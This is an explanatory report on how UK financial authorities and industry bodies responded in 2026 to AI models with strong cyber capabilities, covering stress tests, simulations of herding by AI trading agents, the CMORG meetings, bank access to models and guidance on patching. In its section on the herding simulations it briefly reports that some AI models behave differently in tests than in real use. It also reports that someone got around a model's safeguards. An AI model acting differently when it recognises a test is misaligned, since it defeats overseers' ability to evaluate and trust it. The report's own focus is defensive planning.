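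Firms were good at planning their own recovery but less good at seeing how it affected others. Most lacked a mature understanding of the FPC's tolerance for disruption to payments and settlement. Some chose to process no transactions during the attack because this would make it easier to sort out the records later. Others thought that the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly stopped them from putting the most important payments first. The FCA told them that they were more likely to break the rules by rigidly processing payments in order.

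A customer whose trade does not settle does not receive the cash it expected. It may have to sell other assets quickly, which spreads the trouble to another market. Banks in the test could lend to such customers for a while, but Mackinnon and Benjamin reported that the banks did not know enough about their customers' finances to say whether they could meet demand for loans in a long incident. Eventually traders might stop dealing because they doubted that any trade would settle.

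Perhaps the most awkward finding was that disconnecting firms to contain an attack also disables some of the workarounds that would have kept urgent payments moving. When an attacker gets into one firm, the others may cut their links to it, and the firm may cut its own links to the market. Participants said that getting an outside expert to confirm that reconnection was safe might take longer than their own tolerances and the FPC's allowed.

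Both tests began after the attacker had got in, so most of their lessons apply whether the attacker is a person or an AI model. With a model like Mythos, however, more firms might be in trouble at once. The 2022 attack hit two firms, and the rest of the industry was healthy enough to help. If attackers use one flaw in common software against many firms, the alternative route for payments may run through another victim. Reconnection would also become harder, because a check that found a system clean would give less assurance if attackers could find another way in within days.

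To test this, the Bank could start from a list Mackinnon and Benjamin had given firms of ways to make a scenario harsher. A firm could make the attack last longer or affect more institutions, time it for just before the market closes or during volatile trading, or assume that the first back-up fails. Combining several of these would produce a reasonable first version of a scenario for an attack aided by frontier AI.

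The two scenarios from CMORG's AI Taskforce were the only finished work on AI attacks that Breeden's letter mentioned. They appeared in an October 2025 version of CMORG's Dynamic Scenario Library that anyone may share. Members of an FCA discussion group on cyber security had found the library valuable for developing a range of scenarios, according to the FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025*.

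These scenarios were useful preparation, but they were finished six months before Anthropic announced Mythos and relied on guesses about what attackers' models would be able to do. A firm that used one was also testing only itself, so the Bank would not learn from the exercise what would happen if the same attack hit twenty firms.

At the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, at the end of June, Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, called AI's new cyber capabilities her "most proximate" concern for financial stability. "We were surprised this Spring," she said, and central banks should prepare for more surprises. She wanted the authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before, and to improve the tools for testing its effects in advance. Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks* opened with her call for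 tests of such disruption. A week later the FPC set out its own cyber scenarios, and the Bank said its tests would probably have to give more weight to failures at many firms and along their supply chains.

The test the Bank was running at the time had a different subject. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the scenario as a disruption at a cloud provider and other outside suppliers. The scenario is coordinated with SIMEX26, the successor to the SIMEX 24 exercise. The Bank had renamed its cyber stress tests Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Tests, or CORSTs, and launched the 2026 round in April, the month Mythos arrived. Participation is still voluntary, and the Bank invites all systemic firms in rotation. Companies it does not regulate can join as observers and advisers.

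A cloud failure was a good choice because many banks depend on the same few providers. An attacker with a powerful model could cause such a failure, but the Bank did not present it as an AI scenario. The findings are due in summer 2027.

Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported on 28 November that the Bank would include threats from advanced AI in its next operational resilience test, in 2027. In April it had made only a loose promise, with no year set. The Bank was also preparing an exercise on how the financial authorities would coordinate their responses to several cyber incidents at once.

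The Bank's tests are slow compared with the pace of AI development. The 2026 round will take about fifteen months from launch to published findings, and if the 2027 round takes as long, its findings may not appear until 2028. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete would double about three times during a single test. The Bank could reduce this problem by leaving the abilities of any particular model out of the scenario and focusing, as its earlier tests largely did, on how many firms fail, for how long and with what back-ups.

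### Herding by AI traders

The third strand was about herding by AI agents that decide what to buy and sell. The Bank wanted to find out what would cause herding and whether it could make a fall in prices much bigger.

As an invented example, suppose ten funds each own £100 million of the same company's shares. Ordinary buyers can absorb £100 million of these shares a day without affecting the price, but every further £50 million sold that day lowers it by one percentage point. Bad news then lowers the price by 3%.

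In one version of this market, all ten funds use the same AI model, which sells half of a holding after the price falls 3%. Together the funds sell £500 million. Buyers absorb the first £100 million, and the remaining £400 million lowers the price by another 8 percentage points, for a total fall of 11%. If the model also sells the other half once the fall passes 10%, the funds sell another £500 million the next day and the total fall reaches 19%.

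Now suppose the funds use different models. One sells half its holding after a 3% fall, the next after 5%, the next after 7%, and so on up to 21%. The same bad news makes only the first fund sell. Buyers easily absorb its £50 million, so the price stays 3% down and no other fund reaches its trigger.

The model that sells after a 3% fall is sound on its own and becomes dangerous only when many funds use it. A supervisor who inspected it at a single fund might well approve it, which is a problem for regulators who mostly check firms one at a time.

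Investors in real markets moved in herds long before AI, but Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, pointed out that people hesitate, disagree and panic at different speeds, whereas AI agents with the same objectives could all move at once. Even agents with different instructions might interpret news in the same way if many funds built them on the same few large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

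Herding is mostly a concern about the future. In July the Bank of England reported that trading firms were still using the more autonomous AI systems mainly for research, coding help, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. But firms might rely on these systems for trading decisions if they began to outperform older models in tests. Herding is much easier to study before that happens than during a crash.

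The simulations had no public name when Breeden wrote to the MPs. On 4 June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched them as Project Logos. The partners are the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and two BIS innovation centres, according to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026).

The researchers are building an artificial financial market in which large language models act as portfolio managers. They will also run simpler managers that follow fixed rules, and compare how the two groups divide their money between investments under the same controlled conditions. They want to see how the AI managers interpret information, how they respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The simpler managers provide a baseline. If both groups rush to sell the same asset, the market's design may be the cause, but if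 only the AI managers do, the language models are the more likely cause.

The BIS's *Project Logos* outline adds two aims, to study how the agents amplify shocks in times of stress and to explore ways to change their behaviour. The partners plan to produce a working prototype and a report. The project was still under way and had published no findings.

Even good results may reveal little about trading systems that act within fractions of a second, because the project is about dividing up a portfolio. Breeden said in her Sintra speech that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. She was discussing the control of future models, but the same problem could affect a simulated market. An agent that recognises the simulation may trade more cautiously or more recklessly than it would with real money.

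### Circuit breakers and kill switches

In her Sintra speech, Breeden went further than the April letter on how the authorities might respond to herding. She asked whether markets with AI agents would need safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers to pause trading after a sharp fall, and trading firms use kill switches to shut down a program that has gone wrong.

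In the invented market above, a halt at a fall of 5% would interrupt the first wave of selling. The fund managers would have time to check whether their models had reacted to real news or to a mistake, and new buyers might appear. But the funds would still own the shares their models were trying to sell, so the pressure to sell would remain. Agents that learned the limit might even sell earlier to get out before the halt.

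She also repeated a suggestion from the April letter, that regulators could look at how to build public aims into an agent's objective function, the formal goal it tries to achieve. A fund's agent might, for example, be penalised for selling heavily into a falling market. A single firm would have little reason to do this voluntarily, because its agent would be left holding shares while its competitors sold theirs. The idea would probably work only if a rule applied to everyone, and the Bank had not proposed one.

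Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reported that Breeden had signalled for the first time the need for bespoke AI regulation, but her words were more cautious. She said that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", that a human could not realistically approve everything an agent did, and that better rules on governance and accountability "may be needed". This was a real shift from April, when she had promised only to keep the Bank's approach under review, but kill switches were still only a question, with no plan to install them.

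Breeden also thought that central banks should use AI themselves. AI agents could draw on many kinds of data to suggest how things might go wrong, perhaps using a "digital twin" of the financial system, a detailed computer model that would show how firms react to one another. The Bank could then run something like a SWES whenever it wanted, though it would have to rely on the model's predictions of how real firms behave.

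### A possible AI stress test

By early December 2026 the Bank had made some progress on all three strands, but had not run the AI-specific stress test the MPs had asked for.

| Work | Promised in April 2026 | Begun | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic and market scenarios | A range of outcomes from AI, to inform wider stress tests | Before the letter | One scenario of a fall in AI share prices, published in July 2026 |
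| Cyber and operational tests | AI scenarios in several kinds of test | AI threats planned for the 2027 test | Two CMORG scenarios, published in 2025, for firms' own use |
| AI trading agents | Simulations of herding and ways to reduce it | Project Logos, launched publicly in June 2026 | No published findings |
| The MPs' AI-specific stress test | No commitment | Under discussion in October 2026 | None |

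The discussion in the last row became public on 21 October. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a story by Bloomberg reporters, quoted an unnamed person as saying that turmoil caused by AI was among the options for the Bank's next SWES. A second person said the Bank had made no decision, and a third said there were other candidates. The SWES would be separate from the 2027 operational resilience test, which the Bank confirmed a month later.

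An AI SWES would come closer to the MPs' request than anything else the Bank had considered, because firms would have to decide how to react to a shock and then respond to each other's reactions. It could also test the July scenario's assumption that government bond markets would keep working. But it would not come soon, because the Bank was still running its second SWES, on private markets, where companies borrow and raise money away from public exchanges, and did not expect to finish until 2027.

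AI already plays a small part in that exercise. Its main shock is a geopolitical and supply crisis that causes a deep global recession, and as part of this, AI companies lose value and AI development slows. According to Claims Journal, worries about AI in finance had widened since the Bank designed the exercise, and now included trading agents and weak cyber defences as well as a bubble in AI shares. The Bank would have to decide which of these to test, since firms would learn very little about a model like Mythos from a scenario about overpriced shares.

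## The urgent talks and the first industry meetings, April 2026

The Bank's scenario work took months, but its first response to Mythos took about two weeks. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. By the evening of 22 April, the Bank and some of Britain's largest financial firms had met to discuss it and told the public that the industry was prepared. Most of the evidence about those two weeks comes from newspapers quoting unnamed people.

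### From the announcement to the industry meeting

American officials acted first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the big Wall Street banks in the week of the announcement. On Saturday 11 April, Bloomberg reported that CMORG and its AI Taskforce would both discuss Mythos within two weeks. The story, which Insurance Journal republished, cited one person with knowledge of the matter and said the Telegraph had reported the meetings earlier.

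On the Sunday, the Financial Times reported urgent talks between the Bank, the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC, citing unnamed people briefed on them. It also reported that regulators would brief major banks, insurers and exchanges within a fortnight. Reuters could not immediately verify the story. The Bank declined to comment, Anthropic did not respond, and the Treasury, the FCA and the NCSC were not immediately available.

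According to City AM, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said on the record that Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's cyber range in full and that "we've taken action based on our findings". He then clarified that the range simulated only a corporate network. The clarification mattered because the model had failed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower".

Later statements support the core of the Financial Times story. CMORG confirmed on 22 April that the authorities, the firms and the NCSC had discussed the new models. Bailey wrote in his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026) that the Bank had focused on the subject since Mythos's release and had worked closely with AISI and the NCSC.

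The word "urgent" has less support. Scottish Financial News, in *Regulators and banks in urgent talks over AI model's cybersecurity threat*, noted that the Bank had a faster option, the Cross Market Business Continuity Group, which can meet within one to two hours. The Bank had not convened it. Officials would probably have done so if they had expected attacks within days, so they seem to have regarded Mythos as a serious problem that would develop over weeks or months.

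The newspapers also disagreed about when the industry would meet, and in what form.

| Account | When | Form | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in Insurance Journal | Within two weeks of 11 April | An item on the agenda of CMORG and its AI Taskforce | One unnamed person |
| Financial Times, via Reuters | Within a fortnight of 12 April | A briefing by regulators for banks, insurers and exchanges | Unnamed people |
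| City AM | "Next week", written on 12 April | A CMORG meeting chaired by the Bank's Duncan Mackinnon | Earlier press reports, including the Telegraph's |
| Raconteur | "Within the next fortnight", written later in April | An urgent meeting organised through CMORG | No source given for the date |

All four were probably describing the CMORG meeting that Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) dates to 22 April. That date falls within the fortnight given by the Financial Times but is too late for City AM's "next week", unless the AI Taskforce met separately before then. Raconteur mentioned Anthropic's investigation into unauthorised access to Mythos, which became news well after 12 April, so it probably repeated the Financial Times's fortnight after most of it had passed.

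The disagreement over form is easier to resolve, because officials could have held urgent talks with the NCSC among themselves and still briefed the industry at a meeting of an existing group.

### What a briefing can do

CMORG's members included eight of the largest banks, according to Scottish Financial News. A briefing could give members information they could not easily get themselves, because AISI had tested the model and the NCSC had intelligence about attackers, while a bank mainly knew its own systems. A bank that learns the model can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack has a reason to re-examine the minor flaws it had put off fixing.

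The firms could also agree on common practice, such as how quickly to install an urgent fix or what evidence to ask for before reconnecting to a firm that had suffered an attack. Participants in the Bank's 2024 cyber stress test had found reconnection especially difficult.

Shared suppliers are probably the best reason to meet as a group. Suppose six of the eight banks use the same program to transfer payment files. Each may not know that the other five use it too. Once they compare suppliers, they can jointly ask for a fix and a date for it. They can also share their test results and install the fix on different nights, so that a faulty update does not stop payments at all six at once.

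No one can safely share everything in such a meeting. A description of an unfixed flaw is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who hear it.

CMORG cannot issue orders, so a bank could listen and do nothing. The PRA could act against such a bank only in its separate role as supervisor. CMORG also could not make a supplier hurry or Anthropic hand over its model.

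The briefing also did not directly reach the hundreds of non-member firms. This was a weakness because AISI's clearest finding was about small and weakly defended systems. CMORG planned to invite a broader range of firms to another meeting in early May.

### The statement that the industry "is prepared"

After the April meeting, the Bank and UK Finance issued a statement as CMORG's co-chairs. CNA quoted them as saying that the financial services industry "is prepared for these developments", for emerging cyber risks more broadly and for the "opportunities for growth and efficiency" that came with them. They added that firms would "need to continue to focus on effective practices", including using AI to strengthen cyber defence and exploring how to automate the response to attacks. They also encouraged firms to review recent guidance from FS-ISAC, a global body through which financial firms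 share information about cyber threats.

Reporters drew opposite messages from this. Bloomberg led with the conclusion that the institutions were prepared. The next day, *BoE Pushes Banks To Combat Anthropic Mythos-Type AI Risk* (Davidson, 2026), published by the legal news service Law360, reported that the Bank and UK Finance had warned firms to strengthen their defences.

The guidance was much more alarming than the statement. FS-ISAC's *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026), dated 19 April, told firms that traditional assumptions about managing vulnerabilities "no longer hold" and recommended a "fundamental shift in operations".

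FS-ISAC based its argument on how firms decide which flaws to fix. A large bank usually knows of more flaws than it can fix at once, so it ranks them, often by a standard severity score and whether anyone is known to be exploiting them. It fixes the worst quickly and leaves the rest for later. This is sensible as long as writing an exploit takes time and attackers also have to choose their targets. FS-ISAC argued that AI removes those limits, so attackers can now exploit flaws that used to be low priorities.

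FS-ISAC therefore advised firms to assume that attackers are exploiting every vulnerability or soon will be. It recommended fixing internet-facing systems first and cutting the time allowed for fixes from weeks to days. It also advised firms to prioritise clearing the backlog of known flaws over non-critical upgrades and product launches. It wanted them to replace software that its makers no longer support, and to keep other software within two major versions of the latest.

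Some of this advice is hard to follow while keeping services running. FS-ISAC wanted plans for containing an attack quickly even if this disrupted a service, but a bank that shuts down its payments to stop an intruder is using up its impact tolerance. Faster fixes also carry a risk. Nathanaël Benjamin, a Bank executive director, told the Treasury Committee in July that risk is higher during upgrades, because a bad one can break a system without any attacker. FS-ISAC recommended automated tests of every change, which would reduce this risk, but a bank with old systems cannot build them in a few days.

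It is therefore hard to see how the industry could have been prepared on a Wednesday for a fundamental shift that FS-ISAC had recommended only the previous Sunday. This timing is the best evidence that the statement was mainly reassurance. Both co-chairs also had reasons to sound calm, since UK Finance represents the banks and the Bank of England does not want to frighten their customers. CNA's account of the statement includes no measure of preparedness and no deadline for the remaining work.

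Bailey had sounded much less calm the week before. At Columbia University in New York, he said that one might have thought the conflict in the Gulf was the latest challenge until the news about Mythos arrived, "I think it was last Friday". City AM's *Bank of England* presented his remarks as a claim that Mythos threatened the world economy as much as the war in Iran. He was more tentative than that, leaving open how far the model would find flaws that attackers could use. He was also discussing the threat, while the CMORG statement was about defences, so the two do not strictly contradict each other. But if the Governor did not yet know how large the threat was, the co-chairs could hardly be sure that the defences were good enough.

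CMORG's own tone had changed by June. Its guidance that month described an immediate challenge for firms and said they might have to cut the time for fixes from weeks to days, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). FS-ISAC later wrote in its *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* that AI had advanced faster than many organisations could adapt. The advisory is weaker evidence against the April statement, because some of those advances came after it.

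The argument that the statement was fair depends on what "prepared" means. British rules ask firms to keep important services running, not to be free of flaws, and the large firms had been working on this for years. They had rehearsed in SIMEX 24, and some had taken part in the Bank's cyber stress tests. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network, and Anthropic was restricting access to the model, which gave defenders some time. By late May, some security experts thought fears of unfettered hacking with Mythos were overstated, according to *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (Milliken, 2026).

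These are good reasons to believe a large bank could have coped with one serious attack. They give little reason to believe the sector could have coped with attacks on many firms at once, which the Bank had not yet tested, and even less to believe the small firms outside CMORG could have coped. The co-chairs' statement was too confident, although the work they asked firms to do was sensible. It would have been more accurate to say that the largest firms had good plans for disruption but did not yet know whether they could fix flaws fast enough.

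### The wait for access

British banks wanted to try Mythos on their own systems. Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest were among those seeking access in April, according to O'Donoghue's *UK banks seek access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). On 16 April Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said that British financial institutions would get Mythos "in the very near term, in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

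Five days later the timetable was vaguer. In *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*, Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain (2026) quoted one unnamed person as saying that the rollout to European and British banks might take days or weeks, because Anthropic was checking that it could provide access securely. By then several American banks had the model. JPMorganChase was still the only bank Anthropic had named, but a source said that Bank of America had been part of Project Glasswing from the start. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have access, partly to keep competition fair.

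The British banks were still waiting for access on 29 May, when Bailey told Bloomberg TV that it "hasn't happened yet". He said Anthropic was willing to share its models on a trial basis, but the process had become "somewhat caught up" with the US administration. Milliken noted that Anthropic had been in dispute with the administration over military use of its AI. Bailey said he could not explain why the process differed between AI companies.

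OpenAI partly filled the gap in early June by giving nine major British banks access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for finding software flaws, according to FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool*. The nine included Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide. NatWest and Santander already had access under existing agreements.

On 10 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which *'Safe' version of Anthropic's Mythos model hits market* (Koopman, 2026) described as a way for the public to use Mythos's core architecture. British users had it for only a few days. The US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, because it believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Downing Street asked Washington for an exemption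 but had made little progress by 15 June, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026).

At the end of June, Anthropic said it had permission to release Mythos to trusted American organisations. Harriet Rees, one of the Treasury's two AI champions, told Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that, as of 14 July, only a very small number of banks in Britain had received access, mainly the British operations of American lenders. The chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks had said the week before that the big British lenders still had no date for access. Anthropic told Seers that it had begun to release Mythos 5 outside the United States but did not name any recipients.

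By mid-July some banks operating in Britain had Mythos, but the big British lenders were still waiting, three months after White had told them to expect it within a week. Anthropic later offered Mythos 5.1 to vetted security teams, but that does not establish that British banks were using it.

On the day Seers's article appeared, the MP Bobby Dean asked Benjamin what access firms had to frontier models. Benjamin replied that they were testing "those types of capabilities on their own systems". This could refer to GPT-5.5 Cyber, so it does not show that British banks had Mythos.

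It is not publicly known whether the Bank of England had access to Mythos. Bailey told Hillier in his July letter that the Bank was "learning from the advanced capabilities of these new models" to protect its own systems, and was dealing directly with leading AI companies. This could mean that Bank staff had used Mythos, or only that they had studied other people's results. Later that month Bailey rejected a claim in the Daily Mail that the Bank's cyber defences were unsophisticated. He wrote in his *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (2026) that, for security reasons, the Bank does not discuss its defences in detail.

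### Judging the risk without the model

The Bank could learn how capable Mythos was without having its own copy, because AISI had the model and could test it more expertly than a bank supervisor. Bailey told MPs that he had also spoken to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had been surprised by how far the model had advanced. In May Anthropic agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities that he chairs, on weaknesses Mythos had found in the global financial system. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), a paper from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, cites the Financial Times for this.

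Supervisors could also ask each bank how quickly it installed fixes, how much outdated software it ran and which suppliers it depended on. The earlier stress tests had shown what might happen to customers and markets if payments or settlement stopped.

None of this could reveal unknown flaws in software that a bank had written for itself. Finding those requires running Mythos, or a model of similar ability, on the bank's own code. Officials could therefore form a reasonable view of the threat from AISI's tests, but they knew much less about how many ways an attacker would find into a particular British bank. GPT-5.5 Cyber reduced this problem from June, since AISI had found GPT-5.5 to be close in ability to the first version of Mythos Preview.

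British banks benefited from other organisations' access to Mythos. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation used it to find and fix a flaw, every bank running the software could install the fix. By 22 May, according to Bailey's letter, Anthropic claimed to have found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, some of which may be false alarms. But publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can look for firms that have not yet installed it. FS-ISAC warned that AI tools could quickly match published flaws to the software versions a firm was running. A British bank without Mythos could therefore have a growing number of urgent fixes to install because others were using the model, while having to search its own code with other tools.

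## The joint statement and the industry guidance, May and June 2026

CMORG held its wider meeting in the first half of May. According to Bailey, the meeting brought together firms, the authorities, the NCSC and AISI. CMORG followed it on 14 May with a webinar for regulated financial firms on reducing the risks from frontier AI, and put a recording online.

The next day the Bank, the FCA and HM Treasury published their joint statement. It contained no assurance like the one CMORG's co-chairs had given the public in April, that the industry "is prepared". In the text on the FCA website, the authorities wrote that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber work, with greater speed and scale and at lower cost. Their assessment of the models fits AISI's results, at least for single tasks and small, undefended networks. They added that firms that had underinvested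 in the basics would become "progressively more exposed".

### The five areas

The authorities listed five areas in which firms should be taking active steps. They set no deadlines or numerical targets, so each firm has to decide how much to change.

The authorities said boards and senior managers should understand frontier AI well enough to set a direction and oversee the staff who manage the risk. Spending should reflect the threat, including the extra exposure from old systems that their makers no longer support. A board that now receives a general cyber report every quarter would probably need more specific figures, such as how many unsupported systems the bank runs, which services depend on them and how long serious flaws stay open. It might then delay a new mobile app to pay for replacing an old payments server. The authorities also told firms to consider whether they had appropriate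 insurance, which can cover some of a bank's losses but does not help customers who are left unable to make payments such as rent.

The authorities wanted firms to be able to assess, rank and fix vulnerabilities faster, more often and in larger numbers, using automation where appropriate. A bank that installs most updates in one monthly batch might have to handle several batches a week, which would take more engineers, more automated tests and managers who can approve a change at short notice. The authorities also wanted firms to control the operational risks of working this way, since a rushed fix can cause an outage.

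Firms should also manage the risks from suppliers and from open-source software, which often has no supplier to contact. They need to know which outside applications, code libraries and services their networks contain, and be ready to deal with many flaws that others find. A bank without a list of this software would have to make one, and it might have to renegotiate contracts so that suppliers report and fix flaws by a set time.

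In Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*, Lionel Litty of the security company Menlo Security pointed out that Mozilla had just fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in its Firefox browser, compared with 22 found by an earlier Claude model. One browser update can contain many fixes, so these flaws would be much less work for a bank than flaws scattered across 50 suppliers' products.

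The advice on protection was to use access controls, network security and data protection to limit what an attacker's model could reach. For example, a bank could close internet-facing services it no longer needs, remove administrator rights from staff who rarely use them, and divide its network so that an intruder in the email system cannot reach the payment system.

The authorities added that firms should consider automated and AI-enabled defences that work about as fast as AI-driven attacks. Such software might disconnect a suspicious computer within seconds, before an analyst has read the alert. A bank would have to decide beforehand which machines the software may disconnect, because disconnecting a payments server over a false alarm could stop payments.

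Baker McKenzie's lawyers wrote in *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) that it was unclear whether this advice was for every firm or only for those using frontier AI. The wording suggests it was for every firm, since the authorities defined "firms" as all regulated firms and market infrastructure. But they asked firms only to consider these tools, so a bank may decide against using them. Baker McKenzie advised firms to record their reasons either way.

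For response and recovery, the authorities referred firms to examples of good practice that the regulators had published in October 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025) describes firms that could restore data from "immutable" back-ups, which nobody can alter, and rebuild critical applications in a separate facility that is very hard for attackers to enter. The most mature firms measured the harm from an outage by how long it lasted and by the number and value of failed payments. To follow these examples, a bank that keeps its back-ups on the same network as its live systems would have to move a copy out of attackers' reach, then rehearse restoring from it.

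### One flaw's route through a bank

The request to fix flaws faster is the hardest of these to carry out, because a fix has to pass through several teams. Suppose a bank learns on a Monday of a flaw in an open-source library that reads payment files. An attacker who gets a specially crafted file into the bank can take over the machine that opens it. The library's maintainers have already published a corrected version.

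Security staff first confirm that the bank uses the affected version and that the flaw works there. An AI model can speed this up by writing a harmless test file, but models also create work at this stage. After the joint statement, the FCA asked firms how they were using frontier AI for cyber defence. The FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience* reports that, without specialist tools and review, models could produce many findings that were technically possible but difficult to check. Even when experts rejected a large share, enough real flaws remained to strain the teams fixing them.

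The staff then judge how serious the flaw is. A standard severity score might rate it as moderate, because the attacker first has to get a file into the bank. But if another minor flaw lets outsiders upload files, an attacker could combine the two to get into the payment system. Firms told the FCA that frontier models can find such combinations, so they were giving more weight to the damage a whole route of attack could do. A model can look for the second flaw, but someone who understands payments still has to judge what an attack would disrupt.

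The bank then has to find every system that contains the library, which takes minutes if it has a complete inventory. Otherwise engineers have to search, and AI can help them read the bank's own code. AI is less useful when the library is hidden inside a supplier's product, since the bank may have to wait for the supplier to reply.

Suppose the search finds two systems, a website where business customers upload payments and a 20-year-old settlement program. Someone has to take responsibility for repairing each one. The website has a team, but the people who wrote the settlement program have left, and two departments each think it belongs to the other. AI can draft the request but cannot make either department accept it.

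An engineer can fix the website simply by replacing the old library with the new version. The settlement program will not run with the new version, so somebody has to rewrite part of it, perhaps with a model drafting the code. If a supplier wrote the program and no longer supports it, there may be no fix. The bank can block files from outside or isolate the machine until it replaces the program.

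Testers then check that the flaw is gone and that payments still work. The website team can run most of its tests automatically overnight. The settlement program has no automated tests, so staff have to test its functions by hand. AI could write the missing tests, but the bank would also need a safe copy of the system to run them on.

A committee has to approve the fix before anyone can install it. The committee meets once a week and allows no changes at the end of the month, when payment volumes are highest. These rules guard against faulty updates, but letting two named managers approve a fix the same day in an emergency would avoid most of the wait. The engineers could still install it on a few machines first, and check afterwards that no machine has been left out.

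The invented times below are for the website. The settlement program could take months.

| Step | Ordinary process | With AI help | With AI help and emergency approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw | 1 day | ½ day | ½ day |
| Judge its importance | 1 day | ½ day | ½ day |
| Find the affected systems | 4 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Assign the repair | 2 days | 2 days | ½ day |
| Write the fix | 3 days | 1 day | 1 day |
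| Test it | 5 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Approve and install it | 8 days | 8 days | 1 day |
| Total | 24 days | 15 days | 6½ days |

In this example AI saves nine days, but the bank then spends ten of the remaining 15 assigning the work and getting approval to install the fix. The bank would have to change its own rules to shorten those ten days, because better tools would not affect them. The FCA's review supports this. Firms using frontier models told the FCA that they could now find weaknesses quickly, and that the harder question was whether they could deal with a continuous flow of them.

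### The NCSC's advice

The authorities left the technical detail largely to the NCSC. The Bank of England's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026) links to NCSC advice on why defenders need to be ready for frontier AI, how to prepare for a "patch wave", and what to ask before using AI to find flaws.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, published the patch wave warning on 1 May. He argued that the technology industry had built up "technical debt" by putting short-term gains ahead of resilient products, and that skilled people could now use AI to exploit the resulting weaknesses on a large scale. The NCSC therefore expected a "forced correction", in which developers of all kinds of software would issue a rush of updates.

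It advised organisations to find everything they expose to the internet and fix that first, then work inwards. It also advised them to turn on automatic updates where they can, especially updates that do not interrupt a service. For other updates, Whitehouse recommended Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorisation, which replaces a single severity score with a series of questions, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how exposed the system is.

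Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* quotes the NCSC as saying that organisations will have to either replace systems that are too old to receive updates or bring them back within support, especially where outsiders can reach them.

On the same day the NCSC reissued its guidance on managing vulnerabilities. Ramirez (2026), in *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave*, lists its five principles:

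- update by default
- know what assets you have
- rank the flaws
- make someone own the risk of leaving a flaw unfixed
- review the process.

The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* reported that an earlier version of the NCSC guidance had already suggested updating internet-facing software within five days, and operating systems and applications within a week. A bank that still took weeks to update in 2026 was therefore slower than the guidance had suggested even before Mythos.

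The NCSC was more cautious about using AI to look for flaws. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* summarises the NCSC's list of ten questions, in which the agency warns that searching can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for fixing the flaws it finds. A bank that sends its payment code to an outside company's model has to know where the data goes, how long the company keeps it and which country's laws apply. It also has to limit what a model can change in any live systems the model can access.

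The NCSC also supported using AI for defence. It worked with AISI and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre on weekly hackathons that used frontier models to scan the government's public code, as *When AI leaves the lab* describes. Chichester, a senior NCSC official, encouraged defenders to use AI to their advantage and reminded them that "attackers aren't omnipotent", according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*.

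### What CMORG added in June

CMORG published its own guidance on 4 June. Bailey told MPs that the NCSC "actively supported" the work. The two bodies' advice overlaps on internet-facing systems, unsupported technology and suppliers. Much of the guidance covers the same topics as the joint statement, but it is more specific about how a firm should work.

CMORG's clearest addition was a timescale for fixing flaws. The authorities had asked firms to fix them "more quickly", while CMORG spoke of days and, in some cases, hours, according to A&O Shearman. CMORG told firms to set their own targets according to the risk. The invented bank could not fix a flaw within hours under its ordinary process, and would find it difficult even with emergency approval.

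CMORG also dealt with the approval problem more directly. Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) reports that the group advised firms to agree emergency routes for fixes in advance and to write the trade-off between security and availability into their risk appetite, the board's formal view of how much risk it will accept. A board might decide, for example, that staff may take business banking offline for two hours at night to install an urgent fix. Without such a decision, the engineer on duty has to choose between risking an attack and causing an outage, and may well wait until morning.

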